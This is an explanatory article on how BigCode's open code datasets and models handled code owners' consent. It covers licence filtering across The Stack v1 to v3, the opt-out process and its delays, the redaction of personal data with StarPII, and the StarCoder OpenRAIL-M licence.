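# Consent and data governance in BigCode's open code language models

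## What was BigCode, and whose code did it use?

A code language model is a language model trained largely on source code. It learns to predict how a program continues, and programmers use it to finish a half-written function or turn a plain-English description into working code. Its training data is other people's programs, which model builders mostly copy from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code in project folders called repositories. In 2022 few of those builders disclosed what they had copied. OpenAI had collected 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public repositories to train its Codex model. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that OpenAI neither released these files nor gave any information about their licences. Without the files, developers could not check whether their own code was among them.

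BigCode set out to build a model that matched Codex, using training data that anyone could inspect. Two companies sponsored it: ServiceNow, which sells software for running business operations, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They announced the collaboration on 26 September 2022 and released The Stack, their public dataset of source code, a month later. ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack* contrasts that release with those of groups that had published models but withheld the data. BigCode's *Milestones* dates the release of SantaCoder, a small trial model, to December 2022 and that of StarCoder, the 15.5-billion-parameter model that was the project's main goal, to 4 May 2023.

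### Sponsors, steering committee and governance card

Most of what outsiders know about how BigCode ran comes from the project's own account, *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). Eight of its nine authors worked for one of the project's two sponsors, ServiceNow and Hugging Face. According to the card, the idea came up in a conversation in Utrecht between Harm de Vries of ServiceNow and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and the project was modeled on BigScience, an earlier open collaboration on language models. The two companies then set the scope in a research agreement. ServiceNow gathered the data, both companies supplied computing clusters, and together they contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees.

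De Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face jointly led a steering committee, and the initial core team came entirely from the two companies. Any participant could join the working groups and task forces, which made most technical decisions. Disputes went first to the working group's leader and reached the steering committee only as a last resort. By May 2023 the project had 675 participants, with members in 62 countries.

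BigCode's openness was limited in two ways. Applicants needed a professional research background, so hobbyists whose code was in the dataset generally couldn't join the project. Outsiders also had little say over collection, because ServiceNow's team downloaded the repositories between November 2021 and June 2022, finishing three months before anyone outside could have joined. The community could still influence the filtering, the removal process and the models.

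Hughes and colleagues describe their position on code owners' wishes as "between implicit and explicit consent". They argue that developers normally use a licence to say how others may reuse their work, and that someone who chooses an open-source licence is usually willing to have their work reused or adapted. BigCode therefore began with openly licensed code. Hughes and colleagues concede that a licence is an incomplete guide to an owner's wishes, because many owners chose theirs before code models existed and cannot have had training in mind. For these owners, BigCode added an opt-out, under which code stays in the dataset unless its owner objects.

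The position depends mainly on the licence. If the filter misreads licences, or lets in code that has none, the licensing argument fails and only the opt-out is left to justify using the code.

### How The Stack v1 filtered code by licence

The author of a program keeps all rights in it by default, and a licence grants some of them to others. Permissive licences such as MIT, Apache 2.0 and the BSD family allow almost any reuse, usually if the copyright notice stays with the code. Copyleft licences, of which the GPL is the best known, require anyone who distributes a derived work to share it under the same terms. Weak copyleft licences apply this requirement only to the licensed component, not to the larger program that includes it. Code is unlicensed if nobody can find a licence in it, and its author keeps all rights even when the code is public.

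BigCode wanted only permissively licensed code in v1 of The Stack. Kocetkov and colleagues left out copyleft code because copyleft advocates had strongly objected that models, and the code they generate, might violate copyleft licences.

The team extracted 220.92 million repository names that appeared between January 2015 and March 2022 in GHArchive, a public log of GitHub activity. It cloned 137.36 million of these repositories; owners had deleted some of the others or made them private. The cloned repositories held 51.76 billion files, of which 5.28 billion were distinct.

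Kocetkov and colleagues then looked for each repository's licence. GHArchive records a licence if the owner has set one through GitHub's web interface, and they found such a record for 26.4 million repositories. On the other 110.9 million they ran go-license-detector, a program that scans a repository for files that look like licences and predicts the licence in each, with a confidence score. They found no licence for 112.51 million repositories, 81.91% of the total.

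These counts are slightly inconsistent, since the repositories without a licence outnumber those on which the team ran the detector. BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack* also puts the share with a declared licence at about 12%, whereas 26.4 million would be 19%. The discrepancy is too small to alter the main finding that about four in five public repositories had no licence that BigCode could detect, and that v1 excluded them all.

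For each remaining repository, the team took the detector's most confident guess for every file it had flagged as a possible licence. They accepted the repository only if all of those guesses were permissive licences, so a repository with both an MIT and a GPL text was excluded.

The filter reduced the code in the first release's 30 programming languages from 29.6 TB to 3.1 TB. It kept about half of the Rust code and a quarter of the Python, but only 3% of the TypeScript and little more than 1% of the SQL, so the choice of licences also affected which languages a model would learn well.

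BigCode applied a much more lenient rule to individual files than to repositories. Many files appear in several repositories, and BigCode treated a file as permissively licensed if any of those repositories was. This makes sense because an MIT-licensed file keeps its original permission when someone copies it into a GPL project, and a stricter rule would have excluded the file.

The same rule can also let in code that was not released under a permissive licence. Suppose a developer pastes a GPL-licensed sorting routine into a project and puts an MIT licence on the project. The routine then counts as permissive, even though the project it came from is under the GPL. Kocetkov and colleagues acknowledge this and ask users to report such files, but they do not estimate how many there are. Their figures suggest that copying is not rare, since each distinct file appeared about ten times on average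 in the collection, and one copy in a permissive repository is enough for a file to count as permissive.

BigCode also misclassified three licences. Version 1.0 accepted 18 licences as permissive, but according to BigCode's *Datasets*, three of these, the Mozilla (MPL), Eclipse (EPL) and GNU Lesser (LGPL) licences, are weak copyleft. Somebody pointed this out after the team had run all its experiments. The affected files made up less than 0.5% of the Python data, which the team judged too little to justify repeating the experiments.

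Version 1.1, released in December 2022, dropped the three licences and replaced BigCode's own list with one from the Blue Oak Council, a group that classifies open-source licences. This raised the number of accepted licences to 193. The dataset doubled to 6.4 TB, mostly because it now covered 358 languages. The data for the original 30 grew only from 3.1 to 3.4 TB. StarCoder, the main model, was trained on the later v1.2, so the error did not affect it.

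### What the permissive-only rule cost

Kocetkov and colleagues measured how much discarding nine-tenths of the available code reduces a model's performance. They trained small models, of 350 million parameters each, on different selections of the Python files and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and automatic tests check whether the result works.

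The measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves when it may try k times and one working attempt suffices. Running exactly k attempts would give a noisy figure, so the team generated 200 programs per problem and calculated the chance that a random selection of k would include a correct one. If c of the n programs pass the tests, that chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score is the average over all problems. At pass@100 the measure is generous: a model that gets a problem right once in 200 attempts already earns half a point for it.

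| Training data (Python) | Permissive only | All repositories |
|---|---|---|
| No near-deduplication | 27.21% | 36.67% |
| Near-deduplicated | 37.00% | 44.00% |
| Near-deduplicated, test problems removed | 36.01% | 45.52% |

*HumanEval pass@100 for 350M-parameter models, from Kocetkov and colleagues.*

After the team removed files that were almost copies of one another (near-deduplication), the permissive rule lowered the score by seven percentage points, or eleven to twelve problems out of 164. The team discovered late that some training files contained the HumanEval problems. The last row excludes those files, and the gap there widens to nine and a half points. Every model trained on 235.9 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), so the difference cannot come from longer training.

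Removing near-duplicates raised the permissive model's score by almost ten points, more than it had lost to the licence rule at that stage, and brought it level with a Codex model of similar size, at 36.27%. Kocetkov and colleagues concluded that permissive code was enough to reproduce earlier results. They tested only small models on Python, and they say that larger models and other languages need more research.

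The comparison also doesn't separate copyleft code from unlicensed code, a distinction that became important later. "All repositories" includes both, and nobody trained a model on permissive code plus only one of the two, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from excluding each.

### Did BigCode keep only licences without an attribution clause?

Hughes and colleagues write that BigCode required more than an open-source licence to include code. Because a model cannot reliably trace its output to particular training files, it cannot credit the files' authors, so "we chose to only keep licenses without an attribution clause". The Turing Way, a community handbook on research practice, repeats this statement in its case study of BigCode.

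The statement is wrong, because MIT, by far the most common licence in the data, requires that its copyright and permission notice "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". Apache 2.0 and the main BSD licences have comparable conditions. In the licence count by Kocetkov and colleagues, these licences cover 17.9 million repositories, while the two common licences that waive attribution, the Unlicense and CC0, cover 0.67 million. If BigCode had applied the rule as Hughes and colleagues describe it, it would have excluded about 95% of the repositories it accepted.

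The list of 193 licences contradicts the sentence even if "attribution clause" is read narrowly, as a demand for public credit that goes beyond keeping a notice in the source files. The list includes four versions of the Creative Commons Attribution licence, the Attribution Assurance License, and the old four-clause BSD licence, which requires users to acknowledge the authors in advertising.

BigCode's other documents describe the situation correctly. Everyone must accept the terms of use before downloading The Stack, and these require users to respect the original licences, "including attribution clauses when relevant". The dataset records where each file came from so that users can comply. Hughes and colleagues summarise these terms, but a page later they deny that attribution clauses are present.

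This looks like a drafting error, or perhaps an early plan that nobody carried out. BigCode published the full list of licences, so there is no sign that it was hiding anything. The discrepancy still matters because the reason Hughes and colleagues give for the rule is sound and applies to nearly all the code BigCode actually used. StarCoder can reproduce MIT-licensed code without the notice that the licence requires. BigCode offered a search tool for tracing such output to its source, which leaves users of the model responsible for attribution.

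### How the rule loosened in v2 and v3

For The Stack v2, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues changed where they got code and how they identified its licences (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024). They took the code from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that aims to preserve all published source code, as it stood in September 2023. GHArchive had licence information for only about 3% of these repositories. For the other 96.93%, the team used ScanCode, a tool that detects licences in individual files. They ran it on files whose names suggest a licence or a reference to one, such as LICENSE or README, and applied each result to all files in the same folder and its subfolders. They could now treat parts of a project differently, for example when a project with an MIT licence at the top had a GPL component in a subfolder.

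The rule for including code became looser even as licence detection became finer. Lozhkov and colleagues sorted files into permissive, non-permissive and unlicensed, and kept both the permissive and the unlicensed ones. They still excluded copyleft code, citing its relatively low volume and uncertainty about how the copyleft community viewed training. They also excluded code under what they call commercial licences, reasoning that the code's creators did not intend commercial use. Admitting unlicensed code was the largest change in the rule, but they give no reason for it where they announce it.

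The reasons BigCode gives do not easily justify including code without a detectable licence. If doubt about the owners' wishes is enough to exclude copyleft code, it is at least as strong a reason to exclude code whose owners have granted no permission. BigCode probably included this code because there was so much of it. In the v1 count, repositories without a detectable licence made up 82% of the total, while no single version of the GPL reached half a percent. BigCode's argument that a licence signals willingness does not apply to these files, so its position towards their owners rests on the opt-out alone. A user made the legal version of this point in *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on the dataset's page, which said that no licence means "all rights reserved".

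The Stack v3 appeared in 2026 and, unlike earlier versions, is not a BigCode dataset. Hugging Face's code research team made it, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models* by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Von Werra and Anton Lozhkov, the lead author of v2, are among v3's five authors, who thank the BigCode community for its work on filters and data governance. The team crawled GitHub directly and finished on 7 August 2025. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes a full corpus of 224 million repositories in 770 languages. The cleaned training set contains 15.9 TB of data from 173 million of those repositories.

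| | The Stack v1 | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Maker | BigCode | BigCode, with Software Heritage | Hugging Face |
| Source | GitHub, cloned 2021–22 | Software Heritage archive, September 2023 | GitHub, crawl completed August 2025 |
| Full size | 3.1 TB (v1.0), 6.4 TB (from v1.1) | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Training set | about 200 billion tokens | about 550 billion tokens | about 4.9 trillion tokens |
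| Licence rule | Permissive only | Permissive and unlicensed; no copyleft | Permissive and unlicensed; no copyleft |

The token counts come from Hugging Face's comparison of the three versions. The v2 count excludes the pull requests, documentation and other text that StarCoder2 also trained on. The dataset grew for several reasons, including newer code, a wider crawl and changes in deduplication, so the table does not isolate the effect of the licence rule.

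In v3, a file counts as permissive if ScanCode finds at least one permissive licence covering it and no conflicting one, and as "no_license" if ScanCode finds nothing. The dataset includes both kinds and excludes any file with a non-permissive licence. As in v2, ScanCode checks only files whose names suggest they contain licence information. By this description, a source file that states in its opening lines that it is under the GPL would be treated as unlicensed and included if someone had copied it into a repository with no licence file. Version 1 would have excluded that whole repository.

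The team also gives licences little weight when choosing among near-duplicates. It keeps one file from each group, choosing first by the repository's number of stars (users' bookmarks), then by its number of forks, then by whether the licence is permissive. An unlicensed copy in a popular project can therefore replace a licensed original, and the record of whom to credit is lost. Hugging Face still requires users to follow the original licences, including their attribution terms.

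Anyone who prefers a stricter rule can apply it, because v2 and v3 both label files by licence. The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed training text, applies one to v2. According to Common Pile's *Stack V2*, it includes only code from openly licensed repositories, and a repository with several licences qualifies only if all of them are on the Blue Oak list.

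## How can developers have their code removed, and were requests carried out?

Owners of unlicensed code can keep it out of v2 and v3 only by opting out. Opting out does little for them unless they can find their code in the dataset and BigCode acts on their requests before somebody trains a model on it.

### How a request works

A developer starts at "Am I in The Stack?", a web page that BigCode launched on 15 November 2022. They enter a GitHub username and choose a dataset version, and the page lists the repositories under that username in that version. For v2, each entry links to Software Heritage, where the developer can see when the archive copied the repository.

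A link below the list opens a GitHub issue, a public post in a project's task list, where developers can request removal. The 2024 code of BigCode's *Am I in The Stack?* fills in the issue with the repositories it found and adds entries for the developer's commits (recorded changes to code), GitHub issues and Stack Overflow posts. The developer deletes the entries they are happy to leave in the dataset, or writes "all" to withdraw everything, and submits the issue. Hughes and colleagues say this takes two clicks for someone already logged in.

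BigCode then automatically checks that the account making the request owns the repositories. It stores valid requests so that the code stays out of future versions, and it removes the repositories when it prepares the next release. Until then, the code remains in the downloadable version.

The page searches only the names of accounts and repositories, so it cannot find a file that someone else has copied into their own project. Kocetkov and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a way for developers to search for copies of their code. If a developer has no listed repositories, the page displays "No, your code is not in The Stack", which a search by username cannot establish.

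The first process, in 2022, was slower. Developers filled in a form with their GitHub username and the email address they used for their code. BigCode invited them to a private repository, where they opened an issue asking for removal. A team member checked by hand that the username was theirs. BigCode then marked all of the developer's public repositories for removal, since it could not yet handle requests for individual ones.

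Kocetkov and colleagues planned to let developers withdraw individual repositories and files. They also considered covering code that developers had contributed to repositories they did not own. BigCode later offered removal by repository, and also let developers have commits and issues removed. Its current instructions still provide no way to withdraw a single file or a contribution to someone else's repository.

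BigCode introduced the simpler process with v1.2 on 20 March 2023, but had stopped accepting requests for that version on 9 February. The people who kept their code out of StarCoder therefore almost certainly used the older, more laborious process.

Hugging Face uses the same page and instructions for v3. It applied opt-outs before the first release and commits to applying later ones before each patch release, but it sets no interval between patches.

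### How many requests BigCode carried out

BigCode published a count of removal requests for each of its three models. For the small trial model, *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li et al., 2023) reports nine requests covering 299 repositories. The licence filter had already excluded 161 of these, leaving 138 for BigCode to remove. The looser licence rule in v2 weakened the protection this filter gave.

| Model | Dataset | Deadline for requests | Who opted out | Code removed |
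|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | v1.1 | 31 October or 15 November 2022 | 9 requests | 138 repositories |
| StarCoder | v1.2 | 9 February 2023 | 44 people | No figure given |
| StarCoder2 | v2.0.1 | 20 November 2023 | 91 users and organisations | 1,561 repositories (22,066 files) |

*Counts from Ben Allal and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues and Lozhkov and colleagues.*

Adding the rows does not give a reliable total, because BigCode kept earlier requests on file and the later counts may include the same people.

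Ben Allal and colleagues give 31 October 2022 as the opt-out deadline for v1.1, while BigCode's changelog gives 15 November. The earlier date probably applies to the count of nine, since Ben Allal and colleagues state the two together and add that more requests came in afterwards. On either date, developers had very little time. BigCode had released The Stack on 27 October, four days before the earlier deadline, and it launched "Am I in The Stack?" on the day of the later one. BigCode publicised the opt-out again on 12 December, eleven days after releasing v1.1, the version it used for SantaCoder.

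Repository owners got more notice for StarCoder2, though still not much. Lozhkov and colleagues announced the coming training run in a post on X and added the new repositories to "Am I in The Stack?". The post went up on 6 November 2023 (the date is encoded in its ID number), exactly two weeks before the deadline. They mention no other notice to owners.

Two weeks was short because v2 included a lot of code that v1 did not. A developer who had checked v1 and found nothing could now have dozens of repositories in the dataset. To keep those repositories out of StarCoder2, the developer had to hear about the change and check again within the two weeks.

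BigCode removed 22,066 files for StarCoder2 in response to opt-out requests, about 0.003% of the roughly 654 million files in the training set. The percentage is approximate because the 654 million figure comes from a malware scan that also covered issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project), which the count of removed files excludes. The team deleted 59,442 files because of that scan, more than twice as many as it removed for opt-outs. Honouring the opt-out requests could hardly have affected the model's performance.

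BigCode's request form also has an entry for Stack Overflow posts, but Lozhkov and colleagues list no opt-out step for the Stack Overflow data they used to train StarCoder2. BigCode may have added the entry after training.

### Did BigCode keep to its update schedule?

When it released The Stack, BigCode planned to update the dataset every three months to carry out new removal requests, though it warned that the schedule might change with the number of requests. It also committed that, if it could no longer maintain the dataset, it would stop distributing it in its current format and further restrict its terms of use, including for training new language models.

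The first two updates roughly followed the plan. Version 1.1 came out on 1 December 2022. BigCode removed opted-out repositories for v1.2 on 13 March 2023, according to the change log of a companion dataset, *the-stack-metadata*, and announced the release a week later. A developer who asked just before the February deadline waited less than six weeks.

On 25 July 2026, the changelog for BigCode's near-deduplicated copy of The Stack v1 still ended at v1.2. A three-month schedule would have produced about thirteen updates by then. Developers who asked too late for v1.2 therefore faced a much longer wait to have their code removed from v1. The dataset had been downloaded 20,100 times in the preceding month.

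BigCode did remove code during this time, but from v2. It applied requests made up to November 2023 before training StarCoder2 on v2.0.1, and later removed more code in v2.1. The developer who filed *Legal issue(s)*, the complaint on v2's dataset page, confirmed that v2.1 no longer contained their repositories, but objected that Hugging Face was still distributing v2.0.1, which did. The only reply came from someone training models on the data, who offered to leave the repository out of their own training.

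This complaint points to a weakness in removing code by publishing new versions. People can still download the code from an old version that remains online, so a new version protects the owner only if the old one is withdrawn or everyone stops using it.

In *Opt-out form*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a commenter had counted more than 1,700 opt-out requests by November 2024 and wrote that BigCode appeared not to have acted on even the earliest. A copy of Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats*, a page of statistics about open-source projects, showed only 1,664 issues in BigCode's opt-out repository in February 2026, perhaps because Ecosyste.ms had not refreshed its figures or because the commenter had included other kinds of post.

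Neither count shows how many requests BigCode ignored, because an issue can stay open after the team has removed the code, and one person can open several issues. The counts are better evidence of when people objected. Only 91 users and organisations had code removed before StarCoder2's training, so most of the requests probably arrived later, too late to affect any of BigCode's three models.

BigCode seems to have cleared the backlog of opt-out requests for v1 in the summer of 2026. A mirror of BigCode's dataset card, copied on 29 August, lists a version 1.3 that removes repositories whose owners opted out before 29 July 2026. If the mirror is accurate, some owners had waited almost three and a half years. The entry omits the number of repositories removed.

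Version 1.3 also removed code from users and organisations that no longer exist on GitHub. This helps people who can't use the normal process because they have deleted their accounts and can't log in to prove that a repository was theirs. The same problem affects v2, since Software Heritage keeps repositories that their owners have deleted from GitHub, and those owners can only request removal by emailing BigCode.

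There is no sign that the backlog of opt-out requests was similarly cleared for v2 after v2.1. Hugging Face says it applied opt-outs to v3 before release, which should cover the whole backlog, but it gives no cut-off date or count. In late July 2026, v3's changelog listed only the initial release, so the promise about later patches was still untested.

BigCode committed to stop distributing the dataset if it became unable to maintain it, but it never defined when that condition would be met. The commitment was meant for situations like a gap of more than three years, yet v1 stayed available throughout. In BigCode's defense, it called the three-month schedule provisional and never declared the project over.

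### What removal cannot reach

An opt-out covers only the owner's repositories and does not remove copies of the code in other repositories. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges this and notes that such copies are hard to eliminate because permissive and copyleft licences both allow them. The problem is large because copying was so common in the v1 collection.

Removing near-duplicates makes the outcome of an opt-out request partly a matter of luck. Lozhkov and colleagues describe this step before the opt-outs. If they worked in that order, they had already reduced each group of similar files to one before they processed the requests. A request then removed the code entirely if the surviving file came from the requester's repository, but had no effect on it if the file came from someone else's. Lozhkov and colleagues favoured files from repositories with more stars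 and forks (copies of a whole repository under another account), so requests from owners of little-known projects were more likely to have no effect.

In v3, Hugging Face treated each fork as a separate repository and downloaded only forks with at least five stars. The owner of a popular project can therefore opt out and still have the code in the dataset through someone else's fork.

Hugging Face has the information to go further and find copies of a withdrawn file. The full v3 corpus stores each distinct file once, and Hugging Face lists every repository that contains that file, so it could find all exact copies. It also labels groups of near-duplicates, and could use those labels to find many altered copies.

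Deciding which copies to delete would be harder than finding them. Thousands of projects include the same popular libraries. If one objection removed a file everywhere, anyone who had copied a library into their own repository could remove that library from the dataset against its authors' wishes. To prevent this, Hugging Face would need to know who wrote each file first, and the dates it has are only as reliable as GitHub's records. Removing only the forks of a withdrawn repository would avoid most of these problems, since v3 already records which repository each fork came from.

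**Contributors who do not own the repository.** BigCode lets a repository's owner decide whether to opt out, because GitHub gives owners control over their repositories and ownership is easy to verify. But many projects have hundreds of contributors, while the repository belongs to an organisation's account. In July 2026, a contributor to NixOS, a Linux operating system, found all of the organisation's repositories in The Stack v3. In a NixOS forum thread titled *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, they wrote that they did not consent but had no power to opt out for the organisation. Another participant replied that the decision probably belonged to the project's steering committee and offered to put it on the agenda.

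The thread also shows why a removal right for individual contributors would be hard to design. Some participants wanted the code to stay in, partly because it would make models better at writing Nix, the project's own programming language. Several people may have written parts of the same file, so removing everything an objector had worked on would also remove the work of people who wanted it included. Under the present rule, the owner's choice overrides the objector's.

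BigCode cannot delete code from copies of The Stack that people have downloaded, so it relies on a contract. Anyone who downloads v1 must share their email address and username with the maintainers and agree to keep their copy updated to the latest version the maintainers specify as usable. BigCode promises to email users when that version changes. Anyone who passes the dataset on must impose the same terms. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May 2023, and BigCode describes no way of checking whether they update their copies.

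Even users who comply get only the removals that BigCode has made. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model from the Italian company Engineering Group, trained partly on StarCoderData. BigCode had prepared this cleaned version of v1.2 for StarCoder, with opt-outs processed only up to 9 February 2023. The report appeared in March 2026, so a developer could have opted out three years earlier and still had their code used.

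This does not show that Engineering Group broke the terms. BigCode had missed updates, and version 1.2 was still the latest release of v1 in March 2026, so the duty to update did not require a switch to another version.

Old copies may be more of a problem with version 3 of The Stack. Version 2 contained only file identifiers, and users fetched the contents from Software Heritage. Version 3 includes the contents, as version 1 did, so each download is a complete copy that later patches cannot change. Hugging Face's documentation for version 3 describes the opt-out but mentions no requirement for users to update their copies.

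The terms of use apply to copies of the dataset. They do not require anyone to retrain or withdraw a model, and a later release of the data does not change a finished one. This weakens one part of the complaint about v2, that StarCoder2 broke the duty to update because BigCode had trained it on v2.0.1.

Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2023 that removing specific information from a trained model was still an open technical problem. The reliable alternative is to retrain the model without the withdrawn code. Training StarCoderBase, the model BigCode used to make StarCoder, took 320,256 hours of GPU time, which is too much to repeat for each request. BigCode has also made the models public, and retraining would not change the copies people have already downloaded. Developers can therefore keep their code out of a particular model only if they request removal before its training deadline.

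## How did BigCode handle personal data and the model's output?

Personal data, like withdrawn code, is hard to remove from a trained model. Source files often contain names and email addresses, and programmers sometimes leave in passwords or secret keys, the long random strings that give a program access to an online service. BigCode counts all of these as personal data. A model trained on a file containing a secret key may output that key to a stranger.

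An opt-out does little to prevent this. People who publish a password by mistake usually don't know they have done it, and a file can contain the details of people who have no GitHub account. BigCode therefore added a second safeguard, which Hughes and colleagues call redaction. Before training, software searched the files for personal data and replaced what it found.

### The first detector, for SantaCoder

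For SantaCoder, the trial model, Ben Allal and colleagues searched for email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on a network) and keys. They left names, usernames and passwords for later, so the model learned from files that still contained them.

The team found email and IP addresses with regular expressions, which match text by its form, such as some text followed by an @ sign and a domain name. It replaced each email address with five random characters followed by @example.com, and each IP address with one of five random IP addresses.

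Keys are harder to detect because they have no single form. The team used detect-secrets, an open-source scanner that looks for known key formats and for strings that seem random. Many random-looking strings in code are harmless, such as hashes used to check whether a file has changed, so the team added filters to ignore them. One filter left all keys in a file untouched if words such as "sha" or "hash" appeared in it too often.

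Two measures describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are personal data, and recall is the share of the personal data that the detector flags. Low precision damages harmless code, while low recall leaves secrets in the training set. F1 combines the two and is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Twelve BigCode members labelled 400 files to test the detector. The files contained 214 email addresses, 99 IP addresses and 34 keys. Precision and recall were both above 90% for email addresses and above 80% for IP addresses. For keys, precision was almost 80%, but recall was only slightly above 50%. True recall for keys may have been lower, because the team had used the same scanner and patterns to choose the test files, which were therefore less likely to include keys that the scanner could not recognise.

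In the Python, Java and JavaScript files of The Stack v1.1, the detector flagged about 8.5 million items across 3.6 million files, nearly 6% of the total.

### How BigCode built StarPII

For StarCoder, BigCode trained its own detector of personally identifiable information (PII), called StarPII. *StarCoder* reports that the team collected training examples from 12,000 files of about 50 lines each, in 31 programming languages. The team chose more than half of the files with the existing tools, because keys and IP addresses are rare, and picked the rest at random to limit the influence of those tools.

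Hugging Face paid $39,000 to 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to label the files. It hired them through Toloka, an online platform for small paid tasks, which waived its own fees. The average worker worked 3.1 hours and earned about $27. BigCode set the rate at $7.30 an hour, just above the US federal minimum wage. It accepted workers only from countries where $7.30 bought as much as $16.50, then the highest state minimum wage, did in the United States. Hughes and colleagues write that they chose Toloka after finding that most providers would not give enough information or guarantees about workers' pay.

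The workers marked 22,950 items, of which only 308 were keys. The team checked 300 files by hand and found that the workers had caught 91% of the keys but only about half of the ID numbers, so it dropped ID numbers from the project.

The workers also noted whether each name or email address was in a licence header, where authors usually give it voluntarily so that others can credit them. More than half of the names were in such headers. StarPII could not learn to distinguish them from other names, so BigCode stopped making the distinction. As a result, redaction also removes authors' names from copyright notices.

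StarPII is an encoder, a type of model that reads a whole passage and labels its parts instead of continuing it. It has 125 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as StarCoder. BigCode first trained it on code with 15% of the tokens hidden, which taught it to use the context on both sides of a gap. The team then trained it on the labelled files to tag names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses, passwords and keys.

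This version found only 53% of the keys, which the team attributed to the small number of examples, so they used two other models to label 18,000 more files. These models wrongly labelled a lot of other text as keys and passwords, so the team kept only the labels that closely followed a word such as "key", "auth" or "pwd". Training first on the machine-labelled files and then on the human-labelled ones raised the share of keys found to 81%.

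| Type | Items in test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1,742 | 97.73% | 98.94% | 98.15% |
| IP addresses | 521 | 90.10% | 93.86% | 91.94% |
| Names | 1,298 | 86.45% | 97.38% | 91.59% |
| Passwords | 148 | 70.94% | 95.96% | 81.57% |
| Keys | 118 | 62.38% | 80.81% | 70.41% |
| Usernames | 346 | 52.20% | 74.81% | 61.49% |

*StarPII's scores on 4,000 test files, from StarCoder. The precision and recall for email addresses imply an F1 of 98.33%, slightly above the published figure.*

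The team did not redact usernames in code because the extra training had barely improved the score. It replaced each detected item of the other five types with a placeholder naming the type, except for IP addresses, which it replaced with invented private addresses.

Hughes and colleagues report a single F1 of 90% for the detector without explaining how they calculated it. Weighting each type by its number of test items gives about 91%, so they may have done something similar. Email addresses and names make up almost three-quarters of those items and keys less than 3%, so the detector's performance on keys would have very little effect on an overall figure calculated this way.

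The test files contained 118 keys. StarPII found about 95 of them (80.81% recall) and missed about 23. It also flagged nearly 60 strings that were not keys (62.38% precision). The team later added rules to reduce such false alarms, such as ignoring supposed keys of fewer than nine characters. These rules may also have let some real secrets through, and the published scores do not appear to reflect the rules' effects.

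StarPII was still much better than the tools it replaced. On the same files, the old scanner found 49% of the keys, with about 27 false alarms for each key it found. Its precision had fallen from almost 80% in the first test to below 4%. The team blamed this on the many false alarms in languages such as Go and C#, which the first test had barely covered. StarPII's scores could drop in the same way, since the team tested it on 31 languages and then used it on the 86 in StarCoder's training data.

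### Which data did BigCode redact?

BigCode redacted personal data from StarCoder's training set, published as StarCoderData, but not from The Stack itself. Anyone who downloads The Stack v1 gets files with the personal data still in them. Redaction therefore makes the model less likely to repeat a secret, but does not hide the secret from people who have The Stack. A key can remain there after its owner has deleted it from GitHub, so the owner's best protection is to cancel the key.

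BigCode may have made this choice to give researchers unaltered code, since redaction also damages some harmless files. Computing time does not explain it. Running StarPII on the 815 GB training set took 800 GPU-hours. At the same rate, the full 6.4 TB of The Stack would have taken about 6,300 GPU-hours, or 2% of the computing time for training StarCoderBase.

BigCode also handled personal data differently across the training set. In GitHub issues, it used StarPII only for names and relied on the older patterns for keys, email addresses and IP addresses. It replaced conversation participants' usernames with numbers but left the usernames of people they only mentioned.

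For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues ran StarPII on source code, notebooks, issues, pull requests and Stack Overflow posts. In software documentation and web pages about mathematics, they masked names, keys and email addresses but not passwords or IP addresses. They masked only email addresses in research preprints, and left Wikipedia and a collection of maths and coding exercises unredacted. The sources with partial or no redaction made up about 6% of the largest model's training tokens. Leaving Wikipedia unredacted is easy to defend, because its articles would make little sense without names. The partial redaction of documentation is harder to defend, because installation guides often show passwords and IP addresses, although most of these are probably invented examples.

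Lozhkov and colleagues list usernames among the items that StarPII masked in source code, but they also write that they left StarCoder's method unchanged, and that method did not mask usernames. The usernames were probably left unmasked, since Hugging Face used the same model and filtering for v3 and does not include usernames in its list of masked items.

In v3, too, Hugging Face redacted only the training set, so the full corpus still contains personal data. The company warns that even the redacted files may contain email addresses, IP addresses and keys. It has published no new accuracy figures for StarPII with v3. BigCode trained the detector on code collected by mid-2022, but v3 includes code up to August 2025, so StarPII may miss newer kinds of key.

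### What the OpenRAIL-M licence allows and forbids

StarCoder may still output personal data because the detector misses some items. People can also use a code model to write harmful programs, and BigCode addressed such uses in the model's licence, OpenRAIL-M. RAIL stands for "Responsible AI License" and M for "model".

The licence, which BigCode published in full with StarCoder, allows anyone to use, modify and share the model for free, including in commercial products, but forbids 14 uses. Many involve deliberate harm, such as writing malware, exploiting children, harassing people or discriminating against them. Others are uses where an unreliable model could do serious damage, such as replacing a doctor's advice or making fully automated decisions in policing and asylum cases.

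The licence's clause on personal data forbids generating or spreading such data only "with the purpose of Harming others", so a programmer whose assistant happens to produce a stranger's email address has not broken it. BigCode's FAQ on the licence makes users responsible for lawfully handling any personal data in the output.

Another clause forbids making generated material, including code, public without stating that a machine produced it. BigCode gives the example of a coding assistant, whose maker must tell users that a model writes the suggestions. Read literally, the clause also forbids a programmer from publishing a function written by StarCoder on GitHub without a label.

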